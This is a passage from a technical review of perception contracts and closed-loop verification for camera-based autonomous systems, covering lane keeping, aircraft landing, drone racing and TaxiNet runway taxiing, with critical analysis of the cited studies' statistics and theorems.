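The trees were bound to score higher on the training pairs, because the learner cannot stop until it has included all the harmless ones. Hsieh and colleagues did not require this of the discs, as Astorga and colleagues acknowledge. The test scores are a fairer comparison, but they would overstate how well the trees do if the averages leave out the regions where the learner found no contract.

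The discs scored 0% on the test images in the worst unsafe region, which is also hard to reconcile with the paper's definition of precision. A disc contains no harmful estimates, so under that definition every test estimate in the region would have to be harmless and fall outside the disc. That would be surprising in a region classed as unsafe, and the score may instead count only how many harmless pairs the contract includes.

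Still, the trees' lead looks real. In the safe regions the discs' average shortfall was 3.6 percentage points, against 0.1 for the trees, and in the worst safe region the discs scored 71.4% while both kinds of tree stayed above 98%. Unlike the discs, the trees can follow the lopsided pattern of harmless errors, which is well worth the extra minute and a half of computing per region.

### What the solver did and did not prove

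For each region with a contract, the proof is meant to show that V is no higher than the invariant allows after one step of the vehicle model, for any true state in the region, any speed in the stated range and any estimate that the tree accepts. The earlier study fixed the speed instead of allowing a range. The vehicle model is still the textbook one, which assumes a straight road and no skidding.

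Even this part is not always a full proof. Gurobi approximates the trigonometric functions in the model and, according to its manual page *Constraints*, satisfies constraints only to within tolerances. It therefore sometimes returned a spurious counterexample, a pair that the tree had already excluded. The researchers checked the returned pairs with Z3, a logic solver, to identify the spurious ones. If Gurobi returned only spurious pairs, they accepted the contract, though they write that in these cases "technically, we have not proven the contract to be safe".

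They don't say how many contracts they accepted this way. Z3 can show that a pair Gurobi returns is spurious, but it can't rule out that Gurobi missed a real one. Any harmful estimates Gurobi missed would probably exceed the invariant by very little, so the practical risk seems small. A safety margin in the trees' invariant, like the one the earlier study subtracted from each radius, might remove that risk.

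### Can the car stay out of the unsafe regions?

A contract for an unsafe region shows which estimates would be harmless there. It can't show that the car is safe there, because an unsafe region is by definition one where LaneNet broke the contract by giving a harmful estimate for at least one training image. For a car that starts in one of the 30 safe regions, the safety theorem can therefore help only if the car never enters the ten unsafe ones.

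The invariant doesn't ensure this. Suppose a car starts 0.7 metres left of the centre, pointing straight ahead, and bad estimates lock the steering to the left for three steps. With the published constants, after 0.15 seconds the car is 0.96 metres from the centre and pointing 8° away from it, and V has only reached 0.97. The relaxed invariant allows all three steps, even though the car is heading for the part of the map where LaneNet fails. The learned trees are stricter than the invariant and might reject the bad estimates, but the paper doesn't examine whether they do. The paper's declared starting states also include the unsafe corners.

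Changing the invariant may close this gap. Suppose the unsafe regions are those where the car is more than 0.6 metres out and pointing outwards, which fits the paper's description. The new invariant could require that the car never enter them from elsewhere. With the same constants and a correct offset estimate, the controller could meet this requirement at the boundary as long as LaneNet did not estimate the car's heading to be more than about 5° too far towards the centre. That margin is usable, and the learning loop could adopt this stronger invariant without other changes. It would prove nothing about cars that start in the corners, where LaneNet needs to improve.

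### A specification to test against

Astorga and colleagues offer each contract as a conjecture about why the system stays safe in a region, precise enough for others to try to refute. They state that conformance cannot be formally proved, and they do not present the contracts as proof that the car is safe. Testers could look for violations on vehicles with extra position sensors, or use an image generator to search for pictures on which LaneNet violates the contract.

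*Mining specifications in a new world* (Astorga, 2024) places this kind of work between two traditions in software engineering. One requires provably correct specifications and works poorly on complex programs. The other infers likely specifications from test runs and at most checks them on further tests. A learned perception contract resembles both, because the solver checks its correctness but only tests can support its conformance.

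The researchers also recommend using the contracts for monitoring. In their example, a car is in the rightmost lane of a three-lane road, close to the middle lane and turned towards it. LaneNet detects only two lanes and places the car in the left one, so the controller keeps the heading when it should steer right. At low speed this doesn't break the invariant, and a monitor that checks only the car's motion would raise no alarm. At higher speed the same estimate does break it. The estimate violates the contract at any speed, because the contract has to hold for the whole speed range. Astorga and colleagues extend this argument to wet roads, but their experiments varied only the speed, and covering wet roads would take a vehicle model that includes skidding.

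Such monitoring needs the ground truth, so it works only where other sensors can supply it. Miao and colleagues later wrote that perception contracts cannot be used for monitoring at runtime because the true state is not available.

Offline testing may not need a tree. To label their data, the researchers used Gurobi to check, for each pair, whether the estimate could break the invariant at any speed in the range. This direct check accepts everything that a correct tree accepts, plus the harmless estimates that the tree wrongly rejects. The tree is easier to inspect and takes only about 0.003 seconds to evaluate, but that speed matters much less for a test report than for a monitor. The most informative number for safety would be the share of estimates in the 800 drives that were harmful. The researchers had to determine this to compute their precision scores, but the paper doesn't report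 it.

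## Aircraft landing and drone racing with error bounds fitted to sampled images

Both lane-keeping methods begin with the controller, working out which estimates would do harm and then counting how often the network avoids them. In their 2023 study of aircraft landing and drone racing, Li, Yang and colleagues worked in the opposite order. They measured how far a perception module's estimates usually stray, set the contract's error bounds to contain most of them, and then checked whether the controller could handle every estimate within those bounds. When it couldn't, they excluded some lighting or weather conditions and tried again. Quanta Magazine describes much the same order for the Illinois group's method, in which the researchers first assume that the vehicle is safe with perfect perception and then determine how much error the real perception system adds.

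The lane-keeping contracts were correct by construction, and the conformance rate depended on the network. In the flight study, the researchers choose the conformance rate, 90% for the aircraft, and search for conditions in which a contract with that rate is also correct. This gives them both a contract and a map of acceptable conditions. Such a map would be useful for any camera that works at noon and fails at sunset, but the researchers deliberately leave the worst errors out of the contract to produce it this way.

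### An aircraft that finds the runway by camera

Some airports lack an instrument landing system, the expensive radio equipment that guides aircraft as they land. The study's simulated aircraft uses a front camera instead. Its perception code is real and works in two stages. First, a U-Net, a neural network that labels images pixel by pixel, locates keypoints on the runway in the camera image. A geometric solver then calculates the camera's position from those image locations and the keypoints' true positions on the ground.

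The state consists of three position coordinates, yaw (the heading), pitch and speed. Perception estimates all of these except speed. The planned approach starts 2.3 kilometres from touchdown at a height of 120 metres and descends at an angle of 3°. The aircraft flies at 10 metres per second, roughly a third of a light aircraft's usual approach speed, so a landing takes almost four minutes. It must stay inside a sequence of boxes that shrink towards the runway, or abandon the approach.

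Six equations model the flight. They move the aircraft in the direction it points, let the controller set the turn rates and acceleration directly, and have no term for wind. (As printed, the height equation omits the speed. This must be a slip, since the aircraft would otherwise sink only 12 metres during the whole approach.)

The effect of a steady perception error can be calculated from the published controller settings. If the camera places the aircraft 1 metre too far left, the aircraft settles 1 metre too far right within about ten seconds. A heading error of 1° shifts it by only 20 centimetres. Pitch errors are far more dangerous because this controller reacts strongly to pitch and very weakly to height. If the estimated pitch is 1° too high, the controller lowers the nose by 1° and then corrects the growing height error so slowly that the aircraft ends up about 15 metres too low.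 On a 3° approach, it would hit the ground about 300 metres short. A useful contract for this aircraft must therefore limit pitch error much more tightly than heading error.

### Fitting the contract to the errors

The fitting routine, LearnContract, needs a target conformance rate p, a tolerated gap ε between the measured rate and the true one, and an allowed failure probability δ. Hoeffding's inequality, which gave the margins for the lane-keeping discs, then sets the number of samples:

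n = ln(1/δ) / (2ε²)

For the landing study, p was 90%, ε was 1% and δ was 0.1%, so n = 6.908 / 0.0002, or about 34,500. The researchers rounded this up to 40,000. Halving ε would require four times as many samples, while raising the confidence from 99% to 99.9% would require only 50% more.

In a 2025 sequel, Li and colleagues set out the rest of the routine:

1. Draw n random combinations of true state and environment, render an image for each, and record what perception reports.
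2. Fit a function M_c(x) to these estimates by ordinary regression. It gives the typical estimate for each true state x and becomes the centre of the contract's set.
3. Measure how far each estimate lies from the centre, and fit a second function M_r(x) so that a share p + ε of these distances fall below it. This becomes the radius.

The third step uses quantile regression, which penalises a curve unequally for being too high and too low. Ordinary regression penalises both equally, so its curve runs through the middle of the data. For a 91% quantile, the penalty is 0.91 for each metre the curve lies below a data point and 0.09 for each metre it lies above one. The curve with the smallest total penalty has about 91% of the points below it.

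The centre corrects for systematic bias, as it did for the discs, and the radius can vary with the state. The varying radius matters for landing because a runway 2 kilometres away covers few pixels, and a small keypoint error there can move the calculated position a long way. Mitra and colleagues write in their survey that a single error bound works in fairly stationary environments but becomes too restrictive as conditions vary more.

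The method's weakness is that the radius depends on how common errors are, while safety depends on how harmful they are. If 910 of 1,000 estimates at some point on the approach are within 1 metre of the centre, quantile regression sets the radius at about 1 metre. The contract, and any proof that uses it, would be the same whether the other 90 estimates were off by 2 metres or by 200. The lane-keeping discs also left out many real errors, but every estimate inside a disc was harmless from the start, whereas estimates inside a fitted contract are known to be harmless only once the correctness check succeeds.

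A lower target rate makes that check easier. The radius has to cover fewer errors at 70% than at 90%, so it can be smaller, and the proof is more likely to succeed because the controller only has to tolerate errors within that radius. A claim that a system is safe under its contract therefore means little without the target rate.

### Discarding conditions until the proof succeeds

The full algorithm is called DaRePC, for data- and requirement-guided perception contracts. It starts with all the environments under consideration and all the starting states, fits a contract, and computes the reachable set under that contract. This set has to contain every state that the aircraft could arrive at if perception returned any estimate the contract permits, step after step. The researchers computed it with Verse, a software library for this kind of analysis. What happens next depends on where the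 set lies:

- If the reachable set stays inside the safe region throughout, these starting states pass.
- If at some moment it lies entirely outside, the algorithm stops and reports a counterexample, because an aircraft whose perception conforms would be certain to fail from there.
- If it lies partly outside, the algorithm splits the starting states into smaller groups, discards some environments, fits a new contract to those that remain, and repeats the check.

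Splitting the starting states into smaller groups helps because each group spreads out less during the flight. The algorithm also discards the environments in which the estimates are furthest from the truth, which makes the next radius smaller. It always keeps one nominal environment in which the system works, which in the landing study has an ambient light level of 1.0 and a sun angle of zero.

Li, Yang and colleagues prove that this loop eventually finishes, either with a contract or with a counterexample. The proof assumes that the system succeeds or fails with some margin, that perception conforms to each contract, and that the contracts converge to perception's actual output as the set of environments shrinks towards the nominal one. They tested the last assumption on 80,000 samples. After three rounds of discarding, 71,215 samples remained, and after six rounds, 62,638. Each contract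 lay inside the one before, while the measured rate rose from 85.9% to 87.5% and then 89.1%. This shows that the contracts shrink, but not that their radius goes to zero, which would require the regression to reproduce the network's output exactly in the nominal environment.

The nesting also matters for a more basic theorem, that any contract the algorithm returns is correct for every starting state. As printed, the algorithm does not recheck groups that have already passed. After one group passes under an early contract, a second group may force the algorithm to fit a new one. The first group is still safe if the new contract lies inside the old one. But if regression has moved the centre so that part of the new contract lies outside the old one, the algorithm has never checked the first group against it. This is easy to fix by recomputing the reachable set for all starting states with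 the final contract. The researchers appear to have done this for the landing result, since they show the reachable set for the whole starting box.

The reachable set itself is also in some doubt, because some methods compute it rigorously from the equations and others extrapolate from simulated runs. The researchers note that simulation-based methods meet the requirements of their termination proof. If Verse used such a method here, the correctness half of the argument would also rest partly on samples.

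### What happened on the simulated landings

The successful landing result covers aircraft that start in a box 10 metres long, 10 metres wide and 4 metres high. Their yaw and pitch start within 0.06° of the planned values, and their speeds within 1 centimetre per second. Ambient light can range from 0.2 to 1.2 on the simulator's scale, and the angle of a spotlight standing in for the sun can range from about −6° to 34° relative to the runway.

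After 12 rounds, the algorithm had found a contract and a set of light conditions under which the reachable set lay inside the safe region. The measured conformance rate was 92.4%, above the 90% target, so about 3,000 of the 40,000 sampled estimates fell outside the contract. Hoeffding's margin for this sample size is 0.93 percentage points, which would put the true rate at 91.5% or more. However, the formula assumes the contract was chosen before the samples were drawn, and here it was fitted to them.

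The researchers then simulated 30 landings from random starting points in accepted conditions. Of roughly 30,000 estimates, 29,590 (98.6%) fell inside the contract. The rate is probably higher than in the fitting data because a landing aircraft stays close to the planned path. The safety theorem requires every estimate to fall inside the contract, but 410 did not, or about 14 per landing.

All 30 landings stayed in the safe region, but one left the computed reachable set. That could not have happened with perfect conformance and a sound reachable set, and the researchers attribute it to imperfect conformance. Most violations have no visible effect, because the reachable set allows for the worst permitted error at every step and real errors are rarely that bad throughout. Occasionally, though, bad estimates carry the aircraft somewhere the analysis had ruled out. In this landing, there was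 still room between the reachable set and the edge of the safe region.

In the discarded conditions, eight of ten simulated landings left the safe region. The contrast with the retained conditions is good evidence that the map separates better conditions from worse ones, and this evidence does not depend on the proof.

The algorithm discarded many of the conditions with ambient light below 0.6 or above 1.15, but it also discarded a region close to the nominal light level, where ambient light is between 0.95 and 1.1 and the sun is at 14° to 23°. There the glare makes the runway so bright that the network cannot find the keypoints. At the same sun angles but with ambient light of only 0.4 to 0.6, perception works because the sun makes up for the missing light. A simple rule such as a minimum light level would therefore misclassify both regions.

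The 92.4% is an average over all the accepted conditions, and the rate varies between patches on the researchers' map. A landing takes place in one patch or a few neighbouring ones, so an aircraft that arrives in a patch with a low rate would encounter more violations than the average suggests.

When the researchers tried a larger starting box, 30 metres long and 40 metres high, the algorithm returned a counterexample after splitting the starting states five times and discarding environments eight times. All 30 simulated landings from the states it identified left the safe region. The camera may not have caused these failures, since the algorithm never discards the nominal lighting. With the published settings, the controller takes about 70 seconds to halve a height error. An aircraft that starts 20 metres too high is still 7 metres too high after 100 seconds, even with perfect estimates,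 while the boxes around it keep shrinking.

### A drone whose estimate depends on its past

The second case study is a custom-built quadrotor that flies through a sequence of gates in a laboratory. The safe region is a pipe that passes through the gates. The drone's state has 12 variables, and perception estimates four of them: three for position and one for yaw angle. Onboard sensors can measure roll and pitch directly. As with the aircraft, the researchers ran the real perception code on simulated images. They built the simulator from a neural radiance field (NeRF), a network trained on photographs of a place to render it from new viewpoints.

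Perception here is a particle filter, which keeps a set of guesses about where the drone is. At each step it moves every guess in line with the drone's dynamics, compares the guesses with the new camera image, and keeps those that fit best. It reports the average guess. The filter has no information about fog or light level, so fog can make a good guess fit the image poorly.

The drone system's particle filter fits the definition of a contract poorly. In the landing system, the true state and the environment determine the estimate, but a particle filter's estimate also depends on earlier images. Two drones in the same place and the same fog can therefore get different estimates if they arrived by different routes, so conformance would have to hold for every possible history. The researchers sensibly dealt with this by sampling along the planned route, where the filter's history resembles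 that of a normal flight. However, the measured rate applies only near that route. A drone pushed off course has a greater need for an accurate estimate but may have a worse one.

The choice of simulator may also make the filter look more accurate than it is. The filter comes from Loc-NeRF, a method that locates a camera by comparing its images with a NeRF of the surroundings. If the filter and the simulator use the same NeRF, the camera image matches the filter's map far better in clear conditions than it would in a real room.

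The researchers describe this perception system as highly sensitive and set a target of only 70%, with a gap of 2% and an allowed failure probability of 1%. The formula gives 4.605 / 0.0008, or 5,756 samples. The drone starts within a cube 0.02 units wide, presumably 2 centimetres. After 23 rounds of discarding conditions, the accepted set had shrunk to a roughly ball-shaped region around clear air and bright light.

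| | Landing | Drone racing |
|---|---|---|
| Target conformance rate | 90% | 70% |
| Rate measured on the fitting samples | 92.4% | 72.4% |
| Rate measured on simulated flights, accepted conditions | 98.6% | 93.6% |
| Unsafe flights in accepted conditions | 0 of 30 | 0 of 20 |
| Unsafe flights in discarded conditions | 8 of 10 | 19 of 20 |

All 20 drone flights in accepted conditions also stayed inside the computed reachable set, although more than 6% of their estimates violated the contract. The controller evidently tolerates many errors that the contract excludes. The proof does not establish this tolerance, because it covers only estimates that satisfy the contract, and more than a quarter of the fitting samples do not. Nearly all the evidence for the drone's safety therefore comes from the simulated flights.

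### Converging on the approach path

In their 2025 sequel, Li and colleagues kept the landing task but changed what the contract has to guarantee. The aircraft no longer has to stay inside shrinking boxes. It has to converge on the planned path, and a Lyapunov function V has to prove that it does:

V = ½ × (distance from the planned position)² + 5 × [(1 − cos φ) + (1 − cos θ) + (1 − cos ψ)]

Here φ, θ and ψ are the errors in roll, pitch and yaw. The target set is all states where V is at most 6.48. Since 6.48 is half of 3.6², an aircraft in the target set is within 3.6 metres of its planned position. The researchers take the 3.6-metre figure from the US Federal Aviation Administration. A contract is correct if V decreases at every state outside the target set, for every perception estimate the contract permits.

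To check this, the researchers divide the states into a fine grid and use CROWN, a tool that encloses a complicated function between linear bounds. For each cell, CROWN computes an upper limit on V's rate of change. If the limit is negative in every cell outside the target set, V falls at every state in those cells, including states that nobody sampled. CROWN was developed for analysing neural networks, but here it analyses the flight equations with the contract in place of perception, not the network that reads the camera images. If the check fails, the algorithm discards some environments, fits a new contract and repeats the check, so it always tests the contract it returns over the whole grid.

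The 2025 system also takes orientation from gyroscopes and uses the camera only for position. This removes the dangerous pitch errors of the earlier design if the gyroscopes are accurate, which the analysis assumes.

Convergence is a strange goal for a landing, because it describes long-run behaviour and the flight ends after 230 seconds. The researchers require V to fall by at least 0.001 per second. An aircraft 5 metres off the path has V = 12.5 and would need 100 minutes at that rate to reach the target set. Over a whole approach, the proof guarantees a fall of only 0.23, enough for an aircraft that starts 3.66 metres off the path to reach the target set. The real aircraft surely converges much faster. Within one landing, the proof mostly guarantees containment. V cannot rise outside the target set, so an aircraft that starts 5 metres off the path and correctly aligned never gets further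 than 5 metres away.

As with the car, V adds position and angle into one number, so an aircraft exactly on the planned path could point 107° away from its planned heading and still have V below 6.48. The controller would correct this in practice, but the target set includes such states. V can also fall while the aircraft leaves the region that the grid covers, unless the researchers choose starting states whose whole level set of V fits inside that region.

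The researchers tested the method on images from Gazebo, the simulator used in the lane-keeping studies, and on Google Earth views of Heathrow and O'Hare airports. The Gazebo images covered the same ranges of ambient light and sun angle as in 2023, and the Google Earth images varied in light and snow. For both sets, the algorithm found a contract and a range of conditions in which the researchers report that the system is stable. The accepted conditions again formed irregular shapes. Google Earth's scenery is more realistic than a simulator's artificial runway, but its pictures don't come from the camera of a landing aircraft.

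### A theorem with a missing assumption

According to the main theorem of the 2025 paper, anything the algorithm returns is a Lyapunov perception contract for the accepted conditions. The paper defines such a contract as requiring conformance in every state and every accepted environment. But the fitting routine sets the radius to contain a fraction p + ε of the samples, and the statistical result is that, with high probability, the true fraction inside the radius is at least p.

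These two statements contradict each other. If p + ε is 91%, about 9% of the algorithm's own samples fall outside the contract by design, and each of them is a counterexample to conformance. The theorem as stated is therefore false for any ordinary choice of target. A target high enough to fit every sample would remove the visible counterexamples but would still give only a statistical bound for unsampled images.

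The paper states the theorem without proof and refers readers to supplementary material for proofs. Any valid proof would have to assume conformance, since nothing in the algorithm ensures it. The 2023 study handles this better. Its corresponding theorem claims only correctness, meaning that the system is safe when the contract replaces perception, and applies to the real perception module only if that module conforms. Its termination theorem lists conformance as an assumption, and the proof uses it for all states and all accepted environments. However, the algorithm is still described as producing a contract to which the actual perception module conforms, and the fitted contracts do not meet that description.

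With the missing assumption added, the 2025 result is that the aircraft converges if its estimates always stay inside the contract. The guaranteed progress is so slow that "always" is hard to weaken to "90% of the time". If an aircraft 5 metres off the path drifts outwards at 10 centimetres per second, V rises by 0.5 per second. One second of this drift cancels more than eight minutes of guaranteed progress, twice the length of the landing.

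Later summaries tend to omit the condition that perception must conform to the contract. Mitra and colleagues' survey lists the system-level guarantees of the lane-keeping and landing studies as "non-probabilistic" in its overview table, although its text says that conformance is assumed. Miao and colleagues wrote in 2026 that contracts built from data "can indeed be used to rigorously prove system-level safety". Both descriptions are accurate for a system that conforms, but the landing data show that the landing system does not.

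### Two factors at a time

Each experiment varied two environmental factors:

| Experiment | Factors varied | Nominal condition |
|---|---|---|
| Landing, simulated images | Ambient light 0.2 to 1.2, sun angle −6° to 34° | Light 1.0, angle 0° |
| Landing, Google Earth images | Ambient light 0.6 to 1.0, snow 0 to 0.4 | Unchanged light, no snow |
| Drone racing | Fog 0 to 1, light −1 (dark) to 0 (bright) | No fog, bright |

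The environment in each proof consists of these two numbers. Everything else about the scene, including the runway markings, the camera and its lens, and any other aircraft on the ground, is fixed by the simulator or the imagery. Li, Yang and colleagues report running similar landing analyses with fog and rain, which they left out for lack of space. The two numbers may change during a flight without affecting correctness, because the contract covers all accepted conditions at once. For example, a cloud may dim the light as long as the new light level is also on the accepted part of the map.

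The method needs a short list of adjustable factors, which is why Li and colleagues limit their claims to "finitely parameterized environments". The number of samples n does not depend on how many factors there are, so 34,500 samples would give the same statement about the average rate with two factors or with twenty. But the algorithm has to fill in the map of acceptable conditions patch by patch, so the map needs many more samples as factors are added. If the algorithm divided each factor into ten bands, two factors would make 100 patches with about 345 samples each, and five factors would make 100,000 patches, most of them with no samples.

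Designers of landing systems plan for a much wider range of conditions than the 2023 proof covers. *LARD 2.0* (2026), a collection of images and benchmarks for finding runways, defines its operating conditions by factors including the type of airport and runway, the time of day and the weather. It covers approaches from 6 kilometres out, with the aircraft up to 3° to either side of the runway's centreline. At 2.3 kilometres, that range and the permitted descent angles give a window about 240 metres wide and 155 metres high. The starting box in the 2023 proof is 10 metres wide and 4 metres high. The comparison is a little unfair, since *LARD 2.0* describes where a detector should recognise a runway and the proof has to cover a whole flight. Even so, an aircraft would need another precise guidance system to get it into the starting box.

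Li, Yang and colleagues write that the method's conformance and termination properties make sense only if the sampling distribution "remains the same under deployed conditions", and they call for techniques to detect and adapt to changes. A worn runway marking or a dirty lens would be such a change, and the map does not cover either.

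## Runway taxiing with error rates in a probabilistic model

A proof that relies on a contract fitted to most of a network's errors doesn't cover the worst ones. Researchers at NASA Ames, Boeing and several universities instead included every kind of error they observed and gave each a probability. They then computed the probability that the aircraft leaves the taxiway within a given number of steps, without assuming that perception always conforms to a contract.

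*Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) uses TaxiNet as its perception module. TaxiNet is a 24-layer neural network in an experimental Boeing system that steers aircraft along taxiways. From a colour image of 360 by 200 pixels, it estimates the aircraft's distance from the centre line (the offset) and its angle to the line (the heading). In the main study, the aircraft can fail in two ways, by getting more than 8 metres from the line or by turning more than 35° away from it.

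### From counted errors to a chance of failure

The method has five steps:

1. Divide the offset into five bins, each 3.2 metres wide, and the heading into three bins of about 23° (left, straight and right).
2. Run TaxiNet on images with known positions, and count how often it reports each true bin as each other bin. The resulting table is called a confusion matrix.
3. Divide each count by its row total, and use the results as probabilities.
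4. Combine these with a simple model of the controller and the aircraft. This produces a Markov chain, in which the current bins alone determine the probability of each next position.
5. Use PRISM, a probabilistic model checker, to add up the probabilities of all paths that reach a failure within N steps.

Take a toy taxiway with three offset bins and no heading. The controller moves the aircraft one bin to the right if perception reports "left", one bin to the left if it reports "right", and otherwise leaves it where it is. Suppose that 100 test images from each bin gave these invented counts:

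| True bin | Reported left | Reported centre | Reported right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 80 | 18 | 2 |
| Centre | 5 | 90 | 5 |
| Right | 2 | 18 | 80 |

An aircraft in the centre has a 10% chance of moving to an outer bin at the first step. There, perception confuses left and right 2% of the time, and when it does, the controller steers the aircraft off the taxiway. The chance of failure within two steps is therefore 0.1 × 0.02, or 0.2%. Repeating the calculation gives 0.4% after three steps and about 19% after 100.

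### What TaxiNet's tables give

Boeing supplied 11,108 labelled images. TaxiNet chose the right offset bin for 62% of them and the right heading bin for 70%. The bins make TaxiNet look less accurate than it is, since its average errors were only 1.2 metres for offset and 7.9° for heading. If an aircraft is 1.5 metres off the line and TaxiNet estimates 1.7 metres, the estimate counts as an error because two bins meet at 1.6 metres.

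The heading errors are lopsided:

| True heading | Reported left | Reported straight | Reported right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 95.7% | 4.3% | 0% |
| Straight | 30.4% | 67.5% | 2.1% |
| Right | 10.7% | 37.7% | 51.6% |

The offset table published by Păsăreanu and colleagues contains eight images in which TaxiNet confused the left of the centre line with the right. They write that it makes no such "blatant" errors, and eight is few enough to ignore. But TaxiNet also classified 211 of the 1,972 right-turned aircraft as turned left. This mistake causes most heading failures in the model, because the controller usually responds by turning the aircraft further right, past the 35° limit.

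The study also tests a run-time check that discards an image and takes another if the first triggers a pattern of activity inside TaxiNet associated with errors of more than 1 metre or 5°. The researchers identified these patterns using 5,554 other images. The check rejected 18% of the 11,108 images. On the rest, accuracy rose to 66% for offset and 76% for heading, and the share of right-turned aircraft that TaxiNet reported as turned left fell from 10.7% to 4.8%.

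An aircraft that starts on the centre line and points straight ahead makes 29 steering decisions in 30 time steps. Over that run, the published transition probabilities give:

| First failure | Without the check | With the check |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves the taxiway | 21% | 14% |
| Turns too far | 25% | 13% |

Without the check, nearly half of all runs fail. These figures can't be a forecast for a real aircraft, because in this model a single wrong turn from a straight heading moves the aircraft a whole bin sideways. The comparison between the columns is more useful, and suggests that filtering out bad images helps a good deal, mostly with the heading.

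The system aborts if ten images in a row fail the check. In the model, each image fails with probability 0.179, so the chance of an abort is 0.179 to the power ten, or about one in 30 million per decision. This calculation assumes that images fail independently, but glare that spoils one image will probably spoil another taken a moment later. If one failure always led to nine more, the system would abort at 18% of its decisions.

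### Confidence intervals for three decisions

The probabilities are estimated from a limited number of images, so they have sampling error. Păsăreanu and colleagues used a tool called FACT to carry this error through to the result. It derived an interval for each transition probability from the counts, then calculated the resulting interval for the chance of failure at confidence levels from 95% to 99%.

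The calculation is too slow to get beyond four time steps, or three steering decisions, within a two-hour limit. By then, the aircraft has only a 0.9% chance of having left the taxiway and a 1.7% chance of having turned too far, according to the model. The probabilities for 30 steps are much larger but have no intervals.

Even for the short runs, the researchers left out every transition they had not observed. For example, TaxiNet classified none of the 2,101 left-turned aircraft as turned right, but at 95% confidence the true rate could be as high as 0.14%. Including such transitions made very little difference in the one run where the researchers could compare, but that run had only two decisions, and rare errors matter more in longer runs.

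More images would narrow the intervals but would not correct for differences within a bin. An aircraft 1.5 metres off the line is much more likely to be placed in the wrong bin than one exactly on it, yet the model gives both the same probabilities. Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues (2025) criticise the TaxiNet method for this in *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification*. They estimate how error rates change within each bin and use probability ranges wide enough to cover the change. In tests on automatic braking, their models were conservative where simpler ones were not. So far, the method handles only yes-or-no detections.

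### Errors that last

The model also assumes that the chance of an error depends only on the current bins, and that each error is independent of the last. Păsăreanu and colleagues state this as an assumption that images are independent draws from a fixed distribution. On a real taxiway, poor light or a dirty lens can affect hundreds of images in a row.

In *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025) divided the Boeing images into bright ones, on which TaxiNet's heading accuracy was 91%, and dark ones, on which it was 54%. They built a separate table for each set, then calculated the chance of failure over 40 steps for an aircraft with at least a 90% chance of starting on the centre line and pointing straight ahead. The figures assume the worst starting positions that this condition allows.

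| Lighting over 40 steps | Chance of failure |
|---|---|
| Bright throughout | 3% |
| Bright, then dark | 32% |
| Dark, then bright | 37% |
| Dark throughout | 55% |
| Drawn afresh at every step | 31% |

The last row corresponds to the original assumption. Its failure rate is ten times too high for a run in bright light and far too low for one in the dark, but about right as an average over runs. The accuracy figures imply that about 43% of the images are bright. If the same share of runs were bright throughout and the rest dark throughout, about 33% of runs would fail.

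In other cases the average changes too, as the toy taxiway shows. Suppose that all its errors occur in one run out of five, where glare makes them five times as common, and that perception is perfect in the other four. The table of counts stays the same, but the chance of failure does not:

| Steps | Independent errors | Errors only in glare |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.2% | 1% |
| 100 | 19% | 20% |
| 300 | 48% | 20% |

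An aircraft must make at least two errors to leave the toy taxiway, and glare makes those errors much more likely to occur together. The risk in short runs therefore rises fivefold. In long runs, nearly every aircraft in glare leaves the taxiway and no others do, so the overall failure rate never exceeds 20%. A probability calculated by assuming independent errors can be too low or too high, depending on the length of the run, and the confusion matrix alone is not enough to determine which.

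Watson and colleagues also derive a bound for lighting that changes every 20 steps, in any order. From suitable starting positions, the chance of failure over k such periods is at most 1 − 0.694^k, or 84% for five periods. The bound still assumes that errors within each period are independent once the light and the bins are known, so it does not cover correlated errors such as those from a dirty lens. The researchers advise taking their probabilities "with a grain of salt" because the models are coarse.

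Watson and colleagues' results also cast doubt on another simplification in the 2023 model, which draws offset and heading errors separately. They counted the errors together, which lets the heading errors depend on the offset. With the same images and bins, their model with freshly drawn light fails in at most 31% of 40-step runs, while the 2023 model fails in nearly half of its shorter runs. Drawing the errors separately probably accounts for much of this gap.

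A different problem arises when the system moves to a new place with different images. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* replaces each probability with a range and uses data from the new environment to estimate how likely it is that the true probabilities fall within the ranges. The paper recommends summarising these estimates by their median over all bins, which can hide a poor fit in up to half the bins. The model also resamples the environment at every step, so conditions that last across steps remain a problem.

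### The weakest condition on perception

*Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, a companion study to the 2023 analysis, avoids the problem of correlated errors because its safety condition involves no probabilities. Păsăreanu and three co-authors used only the controller and the aircraft model, and allowed any perception output at any time. They checked that the model is safe with perfect perception, then traced every failure back to the output that led to it and ruled out exactly those outputs.

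The result is the weakest assumption about perception that guarantees the modelled aircraft is safe. If perception violates it, the aircraft can fail.

In a version with three offset bins, suppose the aircraft is more than 2.7 metres to the right of the line and has turned right. It has to turn left immediately. Perception can give nine different reports (three offsets times three headings), and three of them make the controller turn left:

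- centre of the taxiway, turned right
- right of the line, pointing straight
- right of the line, turned right

In this state, three of the nine possible reports are safe, though only one is accurate, and the other six are forbidden. If the aircraft is in the same offset bin but points straight ahead, six of the nine are allowed. Such rules are perception contracts in the sense used for lane keeping. The method also works with finer bins, and the computation took 82 seconds with 101 offset bins.

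Li and colleagues note that weakest assumptions differ from their own fitted contracts mainly in being "completely agnostic of the actual perception components". Boeing can therefore retrain TaxiNet without deriving a new assumption, and the study reports that its industry partner already uses the rules to help set requirements for the network. A fitted contract instead describes a particular network's errors, and fitting it can reveal which conditions cause trouble.

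The weakest assumption also limits what any fitted contract can achieve. For the same aircraft model, any correct contract that lets the aircraft enter the right-hand bin while turned right can allow only the three reports above. TaxiNet gives one of these three in about 74% of cases, based on the study's published error rates. Fitting the contract differently cannot raise this conformance rate. Raising it would take a better network, a different controller or a finer model of the aircraft.

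The researchers also derived a version of the assumption that refers only to the reports, because the system has no access to its true position during operation. In the model, each report determines a steering command, and each command determines the next true bin, so a monitor that starts from a known position can track the aircraft by dead reckoning. A real aircraft does not respond so exactly, and the monitor's estimate would gradually drift from the true position.

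### An image generator in place of the camera

Apart from the run-time check, the TaxiNet studies treat the network as a black box. Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, analysed the inside of a perception network. This requires a mathematical description of the images the network might receive, so they trained a second network to produce those images. Their perception network is much smaller than TaxiNet, though it performs a similar task, and it reads greyscale images of 8 by 16 pixels.

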